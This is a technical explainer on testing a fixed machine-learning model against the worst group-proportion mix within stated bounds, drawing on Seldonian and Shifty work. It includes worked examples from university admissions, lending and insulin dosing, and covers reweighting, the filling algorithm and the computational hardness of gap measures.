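# Testing a fixed model against the worst population mix within stated bounds on group proportions

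## The test, its assumption and its terms

A worst-case test under demographic shift evaluates a fixed machine-learning model when nobody knows the exact make-up of the population it will be used on. The evaluator sets limits on each group's share of that population, finds the population within those limits on which the model performs worst, and checks whether the model's performance there is within tolerance.

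A university might train a model on one year's applicants to predict, from entrance-exam scores, who will earn a grade point average above 3.0, and then use it on a later year's applicants. The admissions office doesn't know what share of the later applicants will come from each racial group, only that a group which supplied 30% of applicants in the training year will supply between 20% and 60%. If the model makes more mistakes in that group than in others, its overall error rate can rise just because that group's share of applicants grows. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and gives the name "demographic shift" to a change in group proportions between the available data and the population the model is used on.

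### Terms

The model is a function θ that takes a person's features X (here the exam scores) and returns a prediction θ(X), which is 1 for "will succeed" and 0 otherwise. Y is the true outcome, coded the same way. The model is fixed, meaning nobody retrains or adjusts it during the test.

The test involves two attributes of a person. The shifting attribute, T, is the one whose proportions may change, which is race in the example. The compared attribute, S, is the one whose groups a fairness measure singles out or compares, which is sex in the example. T and S can be the same attribute, but they can also differ, since an admissions office may want to protect women while the racial make-up of its applicants changes.

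For each group t, the evaluator sets bounds, which are a lower and an upper limit on the group's share after deployment. A mix q is a list of shares qₜ that add up to 1, and Q is the set of all mixes within the bounds. Because the shares add up to 1, one share cannot change unless at least one other does. With three groups, each allowed between 20% and 50%, two cannot both reach 50%, because the third would have 0%, which is below its lower limit.

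The unsafe-behaviour measure g turns the model's conduct into one number. In its basic form,

g(θ) = E[H | ξ] − τ.

H is a quantity that the evaluator can observe for each person, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is an event that picks out the people who count, E[H | ξ] is the average of H among those people, and τ (tau) is the tolerance. A value above zero means that the model exceeds the tolerance. Giguere and colleagues illustrate the form with a rule that the false-positive rate for women must stay under 20%. Here H is the prediction θ(X), ξ is the event "Y = 0 and S = female", and τ is 0.2:

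g(θ) = E[θ(X) | Y = 0, S = female] − 0.2.

In the admissions case, g is the share of women who will not reach 3.0 but whom the model expects to succeed, minus 0.2. If the share is 16%, g is −0.04 and the model is within tolerance. H can also record the size of an error instead of a yes or no, so that g measures severity as well as frequency. Some measures, such as the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, need more than one average of this kind, which Giguere and colleagues combine in one formula.

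### Within-group stability

The evaluator has records from the old population and none from the new one, so something has to carry over. Giguere and colleagues assume that everything inside each group does. Write Pr for probabilities in the old population and Pr′ for probabilities in the new one. For every group t, and every combination of features x, outcome y and compared attribute s, they require that

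Pr′(x, y, s | t) = Pr(x, y, s | t).

The test assumes that, within each racial group, an applicant drawn at random from the training year is as likely to have any given combination of scores, outcome and sex as one drawn from the later year. Only the number of people drawn from each group may differ. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) make the same assumption about features and outcomes in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, when they study how a fixed predictor responds to a change in one group's share.

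With this assumption the evaluator can work out g for a population that does not exist yet. Each group keeps its own average of H, and only the weights on those averages move:

g(θ; q) = Σₜ wₜ · E[H | ξ, T = t] − τ, where wₜ = qₜ Pr(ξ | T = t) / Σᵤ qᵤ Pr(ξ | T = u).

The weight wₜ is group t's share of the people whom ξ picks out. It depends on the size of the group and also on how common the event ξ is inside it. The test is then a single line:

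**the model passes if the maximum of g(θ; q) over all q in Q is at most 0.**

The mix that attains the maximum is the worst-case mix.

As an invented example, suppose there are two racial groups, A and B, and the model's false-positive rate for women is 10% in A and 30% in B. Suppose also that women who fall short of 3.0 are equally common in both groups. With B at 30% of applicants, as in the training year, the overall rate for women is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%, which is under the limit. If B can be anywhere between 20% and 60% of applicants, the worst case is 60%, where the rate is 22%, so g is 0.02 and the model fails. The model would have passed if the office could have promised that B would not exceed half of the pool.

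If women who fall short are instead twice as common in B as in A, errors in B carry more weight. The same model then has a rate of 19.2% in the training year and 25% at the worst-case mix.

Within-group stability is a strong assumption. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) describes demographic shift alongside several other ways a population can change, and most of the others can break within-group stability. Better tutoring might raise one group's scores. The university might grade more harshly, so that fewer students in every group pass 3.0. The exam board might rewrite the exam, so that the same score no longer predicts the same success (the survey calls this concept shift). Even a rise in the proportion of women within one racial group violates the condition as written, because the condition includes S. The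 survey adds that most shifts in real settings combine several of these changes, so within-group stability will often be an approximation at best.

The harm from a violation depends on the measure. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies a violation in which outcome rates change within groups, but the distribution of features among people with the same outcome in the same group does not. It proves that equalized odds, which compares groups' error rates among people with the same true outcome, stays exactly the same under this shift. Demographic parity, which compares groups' acceptance rates, can fail even though the classifier has not changed. The false-positive rate in the admissions example can also change, because it pools women from several racial groups. In the two calculations above, the overall rate rises from 16% to 19.2% when women who fall short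 go from equally common in both groups to twice as common in B, even though A and B keep their shares of the pool and the model keeps its error rate in each.

The evaluator can make the assumption somewhat more believable by choosing a suitable T. For example, if one racial group's scores may change because more of its applicants will come from private schools, T can be the combination of race and school type. The change within the group then becomes a change in proportions, which the test can handle, although each of the smaller groups has fewer records. The evaluator cannot tell from the old population's records whether the assumption will hold in the new one. Giguere and colleagues warn that their guarantees may fail if the assumption does not hold for the chosen T, or if the true mix lies outside Q.

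### Where the procedure comes from

The measure g comes from work on Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They wanted to relieve the user of a learning algorithm, often a doctor or a business analyst with little statistics, of the job of working out which models are dangerous. The user only defines undesirable behaviour, by supplying g, and picks a small probability δ (delta). The designer of the algorithm must then guarantee that

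Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data, a random sample, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm a returns. With δ = 0.05, at most one training sample in twenty may lead to a model that misbehaves.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the November 2019 journal version by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, describes a common way to meet the guarantee. The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to compute an upper confidence bound on g. This bound is a number at least as large as the true value of g with a stated probability, such as 95%. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

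All of this assumes that future data resemble the training data. Thomas and colleagues left open whether similar guarantees were possible when the two differ slightly. Giguere and colleagues, including Thomas, answered this for the case in which group proportions change. Their Shifty algorithms return a model only if it passes a fairness test under demographic shift. When the new proportions are known only within bounds, the test uses the largest upper confidence bound over all mixes in Q.

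The worst-case test comes directly from a procedure in the appendix of the Shifty paper, which uses it to check how Shifty's models behave under hard conditions. The procedure treats a large dataset as the entire population. For each trained model, it selects a deployment distribution "antagonistically": a numerical optimiser searches Q for the mix that maximises g for that model. To build the population for a given mix, the procedure gives each record in group t a weight of qₜ divided by the number of records in the group. The group then has total share qₜ, and the distribution within it is unchanged. Because the dataset is the whole population, g can be computed exactly for any mix.

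An evaluator can apply this step to any finished model, however it was built, but has to repeat it for each one because the worst mix depends on where the model makes most of its errors. For example, a population with a high proportion of group B is the worst case for a model that errs mostly in B but a mild case for one that errs mostly in A.

Giguere and colleagues study fairness, so they write "unfair" wherever g is above zero. The mathematics requires an observable quantity H, an event ξ and a tolerance τ, but these need not concern fairness. Thomas and colleagues list unsafe and unprofitable behaviour alongside unfair behaviour as things a user might want to limit. One of their experiments used software that calculates insulin doses before meals for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and undesirable behaviour meant more low blood sugar than under the existing settings. A standard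 learning algorithm often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. In a worst-case version of this test, H could record whether a patient has an episode of low blood sugar on a given day, and T could be the patient's age band. The test would then show whether the frequency of such episodes would exceed the limit at a clinic with more elderly patients.

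What the test cannot catch is behaviour that nobody thought to write into g. Thomas and colleagues say as much about their own framework.

### Three neighbouring methods

Many evaluators report a model's results separately for each group. Such a table provides the inputs to the test but not its result. Taturyan and colleagues describe a model that returns a positive prediction for 80% of people in one group and 40% in another. If the second group's share is π, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which could be anything from 40% to 80%. Bounding π between 20% and 60% narrows the range to between 56% and 72%. A table can also be broken down by the wrong attribute. In the admissions example, a report by sex would show a false-positive rate of 16% for women, but it would not show that a change in racial make-up could raise that rate to 22%.

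Another kind of test checks whether a small change to one person's data flips the model's prediction. Taturyan and colleagues describe both kinds of perturbation: one moves each person's features by at most a set distance, and the other keeps the features fixed and changes a group's share of the population. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a one-point change in an exam score might often flip a model's predictions, while its false-positive rate for women is 15% in every racial group. Its overall rate for women would then stay at 15% under any mix of those groups.

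Robust training is closer to the worst-case test because it often includes the same search. In distributionally robust optimisation, for instance, the developer looks for the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possible populations, so a search over populations is nested inside a search over models. The worst-case test performs only the search over populations and does not change the model. If the model fails, somebody must retrain it, find evidence for tighter bounds, or decide not to use it.

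The evaluator needs to test the model on records that were not used to train it. Giguere and colleagues point out that if the same records are used to choose a model and to test it, the choice can favour models whose faults happen not to show up in those records, and the upper confidence bound will then be too low more often than δ allows.

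## Which measures of unsafe behaviour depend on group proportions

Under within-group stability, a change of mix affects g only through the weights on the groups' averages. Some measures don't depend on these weights, so they have the same value for every mix in Q and searching Q is unnecessary. Others are worst at a mix between the extremes of the allowed range, so an evaluator who tests only the extremes will miss the worst case.

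### Overall rates

The simplest measure is an average over the whole population, such as the share of all applicants that a lender's model approves. The event ξ is then true of everyone, so each weight wₜ is just the group's share qₜ. The overall rate is Σₜ qₜrₜ, where rₜ is the rate in group t. Since the rates are fixed numbers, the result is linear in the shares. For two groups, Taturyan and colleagues write it as

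P(π) = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀),

where π is the share of group 1. The proof is short. A person drawn at random belongs to group 1 with probability π and then has a probability r₁ of a positive prediction. Otherwise the person belongs to group 0, and the probability is r₀.

If the approval rate is 80% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, the overall approval rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, where π is group 1's share of the population. When that share grows by one percentage point, the overall rate falls by 0.4 points, because people with a 40% approval rate replace people with an 80% rate. The size of the slope is the gap between the two groups' rates, known as the demographic parity gap. The overall rate is the same under every mix exactly when that gap is zero.

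The overall rate can move by at most the gap between the two groups' rates multiplied by the width of the range allowed for π. For example, a 40-point gap and a 10-point range allow a movement of 4 points. With more than two groups, moving one percentage point of the population from group u to group t changes the overall rate by (rₜ − rᵤ)/100.

A model with no gap between groups can still fail, however. If it wrongly flags 25% of people in every group, its line is flat at 25%, which exceeds a 20% tolerance under every mix. Taturyan and colleagues make a similar point about training, and their method controls the level of the line as well as its slope.

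### Rates conditional on an event

A false-positive rate is an average over only some people, those whose true outcome is negative. Write bₜ for the share of group t that the event ξ picks out, and mₜ for the average of H among those people. For two groups the rate is

R(π) = [(1 − π)b₀m₀ + πb₁m₁] / [(1 − π)b₀ + πb₁].

The numerator of a false-positive rate is the share of the population with a negative outcome and a positive prediction, and the denominator is the share with a negative outcome. Both are linear in π, but their ratio is a curve unless b₀ and b₁ are equal, which makes the denominator constant and the ratio linear. Rates that condition on the model's output, such as the share of approved borrowers who default, have the same form.

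In the version of the admissions example where women who fall short of the grade are twice as common in group B as in group A, the overall false-positive rate for women is 16.7% when B supplies 20% of applicants, 21.4% at 40% and 25% at 60%. Raising B's share from 20% to 40% adds 4.8 points to the rate, while raising it from 40% to 60% adds only 3.6. The rate reaches the model's 20% limit when B makes up a third of applicants, because B then supplies half of the women who fall short.

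With two groups, the curve is monotonic. Its slope is b₀b₁(m₁ − m₀) divided by the square of the denominator, so it always has the same sign as m₁ − m₀. The worst case is therefore at one end of the allowed range, as it is for an overall rate.

Taturyan and colleagues also derive a straight line for the true-positive rate, but in that formula π is group 1's share of the people whose true outcome is positive. They also consider a different shift, which changes the groups' shares among those people while keeping the overall frequency of positive outcomes the same. An evaluator whose bounds apply to all applicants can't use them directly in that formula. In the admissions example, when group B makes up 30% of applicants, it makes up 46% of the women who fall short, and when it makes up 60% of applicants, it makes up 75% of them.

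### Gaps between the groups whose shares change

Suppose the compared attribute S and the shifting attribute T are the same, for example race. Under within-group stability, a change in the racial make-up of applicants cannot widen the gap in acceptance rates between races. The acceptance rate of group a is an average over only the people with T = a, so the weight on group a is qₐ/qₐ = 1, whatever its share. In the 80% and 40% example, the gap is 40 points whether group 1 is 5% or 95% of the population. Gaps in false-positive or true-positive rates stay fixed for the same reason.

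The worst-case test adds no information for these measures, because every mix in Q gives the same value as the old population. A pass means only that the old gap was within tolerance.

A real gap between such groups can still change after deployment, but only if something changes within the groups. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which two kinds of gap carry over to a new setting. The demographic parity gap carries over if the distribution of the model's inputs within each group stays the same. For the equalized odds gap, that distribution only has to stay the same among people in the same group with the same true outcome. Within-group stability implies both conditions.

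They then studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 against 40, but a different age mix alone could not have widened a gap between age groups. In statistical tests, the frequency of three conditions differed even among patients of the same age and sex, and so did the images. For example, among women over 65 with one common diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

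A stable gap between groups is weaker evidence that nothing has changed within them. When Schrouff and colleagues moved a model that predicts long hospital stays from general to specialised intensive care units, the largest gap between age groups was about 7% in both settings. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served badly in the general units, whereas it favoured them in the specialised ones.

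Some measures that look like gaps between groups depend on the mix because their formulas include the overall population. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, lets users calculate the demographic parity difference either between groups or against the overall rate. When two groups with rates of 80% and 40% are equally large, each is 20 points from the overall rate. If the group with the 40% rate shrinks to 10% of the population, the overall rate rises to 76% and that group is 36 points below it.

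*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes another such measure, γ-statistical parity, which multiplies a subgroup's gap by its share of the population. If the comparison is with everyone outside the subgroup, a 40-point gap scores 0.04 when the subgroup is 10% of the population and 0.20 when it is 50%. The score can therefore exceed the tolerance just because the subgroup has grown.

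Some gap measures often can't be calculated when one group is very small. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people over two groups, two true outcomes and two predictions, and computed six gap measures for each. When one group held nearly everyone, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates were usually undefined, because the small group had nobody with the relevant outcome. The acceptance-rate gap was undefined only when a group was empty.

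Brzezinski and colleagues also found that the spread of possible acceptance-rate gaps changes with the groups' sizes. This is consistent with the result that the gap stays fixed, because they gave every possible table of counts equal weight, whereas the worst-case test evaluates one model whose rates in each group are already set. Their result is still a reason to keep the lower bound on every compared group above zero, since the gap is undefined when a group is empty.

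The choice of T can also make T differ from S. For example, the evaluator might split racial groups by type of school, as suggested in the previous section, if the balance of schools within a race might change. If S is still race, each race's acceptance rate is then an average over school types, so the gap between races can change with the mix of schools.

### Gaps between groups of a different attribute

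When S and T are different attributes, each compared group has its own mix of T-groups. Take a lender that compares approval rates for men and women while the regions its applicants come from may change. If fₜ is the proportion of women among applicants from region t, and rₜ is now the approval rate for women there, the overall approval rate for women is

Σₜ qₜfₜrₜ / Σₜ qₜfₜ.

The formula for men replaces fₜ with 1 − fₜ and women's approval rates with men's. The gap is the difference between two ratios that can have different denominators. With only two regions, it can therefore both rise and fall as the regions' shares change, which neither an overall rate nor a single conditional rate can do.

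Two invented cases show how this happens. In the first, each region has equal numbers of male and female applicants. The model approves 30% of men in both regions, but it approves 30% of women in the north and 10% in the south. If the north supplies 80% of applicants, the approval rate for women is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, against 30% for men, and the gap of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.05. If the north's share drops to 50%, the rate for women is 20%, the gap is 0.10 and the model fails.

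The gap here grows linearly, at 0.2 times the south's share of applicants, because the proportion of women is the same in both regions and the denominators do not change. The gap reaches the tolerance when the south makes up 25% of applicants. Giguere and colleagues also use the "80% rule" in their experiments, which requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. The model would pass this rule at the first mix, where the rate for women is 87% of the rate for men, but fail it at the second, where it is 67%.

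An evaluator could predict that failure from a table of approval rates by region and sex, which would show a 20-point gap between men and women in the south. In the second case, the table shows no gap in either region. The model approves 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south, regardless of sex, but men make up 90% of northern applicants and 10% of southern ones.

| North's share of applicants | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Gap |
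|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 21% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 79% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If all applicants come from one region, men and women have the same approval rate. At an even split, 90% of men come from the north and 90% of women from the south, so the approval rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% for men and 26% for women. If the north's share can range from 10% to 90% and the tolerance for the gap between the two rates is 0.30, the model would pass at both ends of the range and fail in the middle. The evaluator therefore has to search inside the range, which is harder to compute than checking only the ends.

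Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 are a well-known example of a gap that comes from composition. Across six departments, the admission rate for women was 14.17 percentage points lower than the rate for men. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) divides this difference among the departments and concludes that it came mainly from which departments people applied to. Here S is sex and T is department. People rather than a model made these decisions, but the arithmetic is the same. A change in the departments' shares of applications could have widened or narrowed the gap even if no department had changed how it treated men or women.

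A gap of this kind stays fixed if each compared group has the same rate in every T-group. If the lender's model approved 30% of men and 25% of women in both regions, for example, the gap would be 0.05 under any regional mix. Treating men and women equally within each region is not enough to keep the gap fixed, as the second case shows.

### Changes in outcome rates inside a group

The previous section mentioned the result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds survives a change in outcome rates inside groups, while demographic parity can fail. The formula for a group's acceptance rate shows why parity fails. If p is the share of the group with a positive outcome, the rate is

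p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. This is the straight line for overall rates again, with the two outcomes in place of the two groups and a slope of TPR − FPR. The more informative the model is, the more its acceptance rate responds to a change in p.

For example, suppose a model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each of two groups, and half of each group has a positive outcome. The model accepts 50% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. If positive outcomes rise to 70% in one group, the model accepts 62% of that group, and demographic parity fails by 12 points. Equalized odds still holds because TPR and FPR stay the same. Predictive parity requires the share of accepted people who have a positive outcome to be equal across groups. It also fails, because that share rises from 80% to about 90% in the group that changed.

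The paper also proves that demographic parity can rarely survive such a change. If a model satisfies it both before and after, then either the model is uninformative in both groups (TPR equals FPR), or the changes in p stand in one exact ratio:

(change in p₀) / (change in p₁) = (TPR₁ − FPR₁) / (TPR₀ − FPR₀).

If predictions were equally informative in both groups, p would have to change by the same number of points in each. In a test on synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 at every shift size, while the demographic parity gap rose from near zero to more than 0.2.

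*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from an input before it makes a prediction. If these have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, they still do after outcome rates change, but if they match only across whole groups, a change in outcome rates can make the distributions differ.

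One of their examples of such a change is that developers often deliberately discard some of the positive cases in a dataset. If the developers choose the cases at random within a group, only the outcome rate changes. Another of their examples, a disease that becomes more common in one group because doctors update the diagnostic criteria to fit that group better, is doubtful because new criteria would probably also change which symptoms the diagnosed patients have.

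The protection for equalized odds does not automatically extend to a second attribute. Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of the northern applicants who would repay and 50% of the southern ones, regardless of sex, and that half of the men and half of the women who would repay live in each region. The true-positive rate is then 70% for both sexes. If repayment becomes more common among southern women, so that twice as many of them would repay, two thirds of the women who would repay are southern, and the rate for women falls to 63%. The theorem still holds for groups defined by region and sex together, but it no longer applies to sex alone, because the regional mix of women who would repay has changed.

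## Computing the worst proportions within the bounds

An evaluator can find the worst-case mix for an overall rate by hand. A rate conditional on an event takes a few more steps, and a gap between two such rates can require searching the interior of Q. All three calculations require consistent bounds and a way to compute g for a mix nobody has observed.

### Checking the bounds and reweighting the records

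Suppose a clinic tests software that proposes insulin doses, and the age mix of its patients may change. H indicates whether a proposed dose is unsafe, so the measure is the share of patients for whom the software proposes an unsafe dose.

| Age band | Unsafe rate | Old share | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 40 | 1% | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| B, 40 to 64 | 4% | 30% | 20% | 45% |
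| C, 65 and over | 10% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

In the old population the overall rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

Group proportions must add up to 100%, so a mix within the bounds exists exactly when the lower limits add up to at most 100% and the upper limits add up to at least 100%. Here the lower limits add up to 70% and the upper limits to 145%, so the bounds are consistent. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, state this condition for "probability intervals", the name for such bounds in the theory of imprecise probability.

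They also give a condition for each limit to be reachable. If the clinic had written 85% as the upper limit for A, no mix could reach it, because B and C together make up at least 25%. *CreINNs* (2024), a paper on neural networks that output probability intervals, gives the correction, from 1994 work by de Campos and colleagues. The effective upper limit is the smaller of the stated limit and 100% minus the other groups' lower limits, which is 75% here. The effective lower limit is the larger of the stated limit and 100% minus the other groups' upper limits. The correction leaves Q unchanged, but the evaluator can use it to see which stated limits have no effect.

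To compute g for a candidate mix, the evaluator reweights the existing records, as in the Shifty procedure described earlier. Giguere and colleagues prove that the weights produce the new mix without breaking within-group stability. Their theorem sets

Pr′(x, y, s, t) = qₜ · N(x, y, s, t) / N(t),

where N(x, y, s, t) is the number of records with that combination of features, outcome, compared attribute and group, and N(t) is the number of records in group t. The proof splits the joint probability into the probability of the group and the probability of everything else given the group. The first factor is qₜ by choice. Within-group stability keeps the second at its old value, which in a dataset is N(x, y, s, t)/N(t). The theorem needs at least one record from every group, since no weight can make up for a group that is missing.

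Under the new mix, each record in group t counts qₜ/pₜ times, where pₜ is the group's old share and qₜ is its new share. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records, with 6 unsafe proposals among 600 patients in A, 12 among 300 in B and 10 among 100 in C. If the new mix is 45% A, 30% B and 25% C, a record counts 0.75 times in A, once in B and 2.5 times in C. The 28 unsafe proposals then count as 4.5 + 12 + 25 = 41.5, or 4.15% of 1,000.

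Another theorem by Giguere and colleagues covers rates conditional on an event ξ. Its weight simplifies to qₜ/pₜ multiplied by Pr(ξ)/Pr′(ξ), a factor common to all groups that adjusts for the change in the event's frequency. In the version of the admissions example where women who fall short are twice as common in B, raising B from 30% to 60% of applicants makes qₜ/pₜ equal to 2 for B, but also makes such women more common overall by a factor of 1.6/1.3. A record from B therefore counts 2 × 1.3/1.6 ≈ 1.63 times and one from A about 0.46 times, which gives the false-positive rate of 25% found earlier.

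### Filling the shares for an overall rate

For an overall rate, the evaluator does not need to try many mixes. The worst one comes from a short procedure:

1. Give every group its lower limit. In the clinic, A, B and C get 45%, 20% and 5%, which leaves 30% of the population to assign.
2. Raise the group with the highest unsafe rate as far as its upper limit allows. C takes 20 points and reaches 25%, which leaves 10.
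3. Do the same with the next-highest group, and continue until nothing is left. B takes the last 10 points and reaches 30%, while A stays at 45%.

The worst-case rate is 0.45 × 1% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.25 × 10% = 4.15%. The software passes if the tolerance is 5% and fails if it is 4%.

No other mix within the bounds has a higher overall unsafe rate. If a mix has one group below its upper limit and a group with a lower unsafe rate above its lower limit, moving a little of the population from the safer group to the less safe one keeps the mix within bounds and raises the overall rate, so the original mix was not the worst. The filled mix is the only one that allows no such move, apart from ties between groups with equal rates.

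The highest rate any allowed mix can produce is 4.15%, and two shortcuts get it wrong. Setting every group to its upper limit gives 5.05%, because the shares add up to 145%, so the software would wrongly fail a test with a 5% tolerance. Raising C to 25% and shrinking A and B in proportion gives shares of 50%, 25% and 25% and a rate of 4.0%, so the software would wrongly pass if the tolerance were 4.1%.

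The filled mix also shows which limits affect the worst case. B is the only group strictly between its limits, so its share adjusts when another group's limit changes. Raising C's upper limit by one point replaces patients with a 4% rate by patients with a 10% rate, which adds 0.06 points to the worst case. Lowering A's lower limit by one point adds 0.03 points, and small changes to either of B's limits add nothing. A clinic that can research only one number should therefore find out how many elderly patients to expect.

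The theory of probability intervals also gives this figure. Destercke and colleagues show that the largest share several groups can have together is either the sum of their upper limits or 100% minus the sum of the other groups' lower limits, whichever is smaller. This is 55% for B and C together and 25% for C alone, and the filled mix reaches both maxima at once. Every patient has a rate of at least 1%, patients in B and C have another 3 points, and those in C have 6 more on top of that, so the worst case is 1% + 0.55 × 3% + 0.25 × 6% = 4.15%.

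Researchers who plan under uncertainty have used the filling method for years. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a review, describes an agent that chooses actions while an adversary sets the probabilities of what happens next, within given intervals. The adversary minimises the agent's reward, so the review's algorithm fills outcomes from the lowest value up, whereas the worst-case test fills groups from the highest unsafe rate down. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which describes software for such problems, traces the interval model to work by Givan and colleagues in 2000. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still uses the filling method to set the adversary's probabilities for every state and action in each round of a longer calculation.

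That is practical because filling takes little more computation than sorting the groups by their rates. Sorting k groups takes roughly k log k comparisons, so the method can handle thousands of groups. Checking mixes one by one is much slower. In steps of one percentage point, there are 5,151 ways to divide a population among three groups, about 4.6 million for five groups and more than 4 trillion for ten, before the bounds rule any out.

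### Conditional rates

The previous section showed that with two groups, a conditional rate is worst at one end of the allowed range. With more groups, the counterpart of an end is a corner of Q, which is a mix with every group except at most one at its lower or upper limit. A conditional rate is

R(q) = Σₜ qₜbₜmₜ / Σₜ qₜbₜ,

where bₜ is again the share of group t that the event ξ picks out and mₜ is the average of H among those people. Since the denominator is positive, R(q) is at most some value v exactly when

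Σₜ qₜbₜ(mₜ − v) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is linear in the shares, and every mix in Q is a weighted average of corners, so if the inequality holds at every corner, it holds throughout Q. Therefore, if v is the highest rate at any corner, no mix in Q has a rate above v.

Listing the corners takes too long when there are many groups. With 20 groups of equal size, each allowed to shrink or grow by up to half, Q has 184,756 corners. The inequality gives a faster method. The evaluator sets v to the tolerance τ, gives each group the score bₜ(mₜ − τ), and runs the filling procedure with these scores in place of the unsafe rates. The model fails if the sum is above zero.

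Filling groups in order of their unsafe rates can miss the worst mix. Suppose the clinic's limit applies only to patients who also take blood-pressure tablets, who make up 5% of band A and half of each of the other two. The unsafe rates among these patients are still 1%, 4% and 10%, and the tolerance is 6.5%. Filling by unsafe rate gives the same mix as before and an overall rate of 6.29%, which would pass. But the scores are about −0.3 for A, −1.3 for B and 1.8 for C, so A should be filled before B. After C has reached 25%, the last 10 percentage points therefore go to A, and the overall rate is 6.64%, which exceeds the tolerance. Few patients in A take the tablets, so adding patients from A lowers the overall rate less than adding patients from B does.

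To find the worst rate itself, the evaluator sets v to the rate just found, recalculates the scores and fills again, repeating these steps until the rate stops rising. In this example, the second round gives the same mix, so 6.64% is the maximum.

### Gaps and other combinations of rates

The argument about corners fails for a gap between two conditional rates with different denominators. Clearing the denominators from the inequality "gap ≤ v" multiplies shares by other shares, which makes the expression quadratic in the mix. A quadratic expression can be negative at every corner but positive somewhere between them. For example, the lender's approval gap between men and women was widest at an even split of regions. The 80% rule has the same problem because it divides one conditional rate by another.

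Giguere and colleagues used a general numerical optimiser so that one procedure could handle all these measures. Their method, simplicial homology optimisation, samples points across the allowed region and joins them into a mesh of triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It uses the mesh to find areas that may each contain a separate peak, then runs a local search in each, because a single local search could stop at the nearest peak and miss a higher one. The method also works when the measure has kinks, such as those created by the absolute values in gap measures. The Shifty fairness test needs this kind of search even for a single conditional rate, because it maximises an upper confidence bound rather than the rate itself, and the bound includes a standard deviation that also changes with the mix.

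Giguere and colleagues chose the method because it converges to the global optimum, but that guarantee applies only to long runs. If a run stops early and misses the global maximum, its estimate of the worst case is too low. A fail is therefore more reliable than a pass. Any mix in Q with g above zero proves that the model fails, however the evaluator found it, but a pass is correct only if the search missed no such mix.

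Some problems of this type are NP-hard. Matsui (1995), in *NP-hardness of Linear Multiplicative Programming and Related Problems*, proves this for maximising 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ under linear constraints. An algorithm that solved this problem in time polynomial in its size could also be used to solve a large class of puzzles for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. Matsui shows that one of these puzzles can be rewritten as a problem of maximising a sum of two ratios. The puzzle is to choose columns from a table of zeros and ones so that every row has exactly one 1 in the chosen columns.

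The proof of Matsui's theorem depends on many constraints that tie variables to one another. The basic worst-case test only limits each share to a range and fixes their total, so the theorem does not show that this test is hard. The test may become hard if evaluators add further linear conditions, such as limits on combined shares.

For the measures in common use, the difficulty depends more on the number of ratios than on the number of groups. *Solving the Sum-of-Ratios Problem by an Interior-Point Method* (2001) reduces a problem with p ratios to a search over p variables, with an easier, convex problem to solve at each point. The lender can similarly require women's approval rate to be at most r, which is a linear condition on the regions' shares, and find the highest possible approval rate for men. This problem has a single ratio and linear constraints, so standard software solves it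 quickly. The lender repeats this for r = 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and keeps the largest difference between the men's rate and r. The true worst gap in men's favor is at most 0.001 larger. A second sweep with the sexes swapped finds the worst gap in women's favor.

Unlike a general optimiser, the sweep has a limit on its error, and it works for any number of regions. It takes much more computation when the measure combines more rates. Giguere and colleagues' measure for equalized odds adds a gap in false-positive rates to a gap in false-negative rates, so it contains four ratios. The lender would have to sweep over three of them, and trying 100 values for each would mean solving a million separate problems.

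*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) also divides the difficult variables' ranges into small cells and solves a convex problem in each. A 2013 theorem of Mittal and Schulz, restated in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), shows the same dependence on the number of ratios. Its method for approximating the largest sum of ratios runs in polynomial time when the number of ratios is fixed, but the exponent grows as ratios are added. The theorem concerns yes-or-no choices, such as which products to stock, so it does not apply directly to shares.

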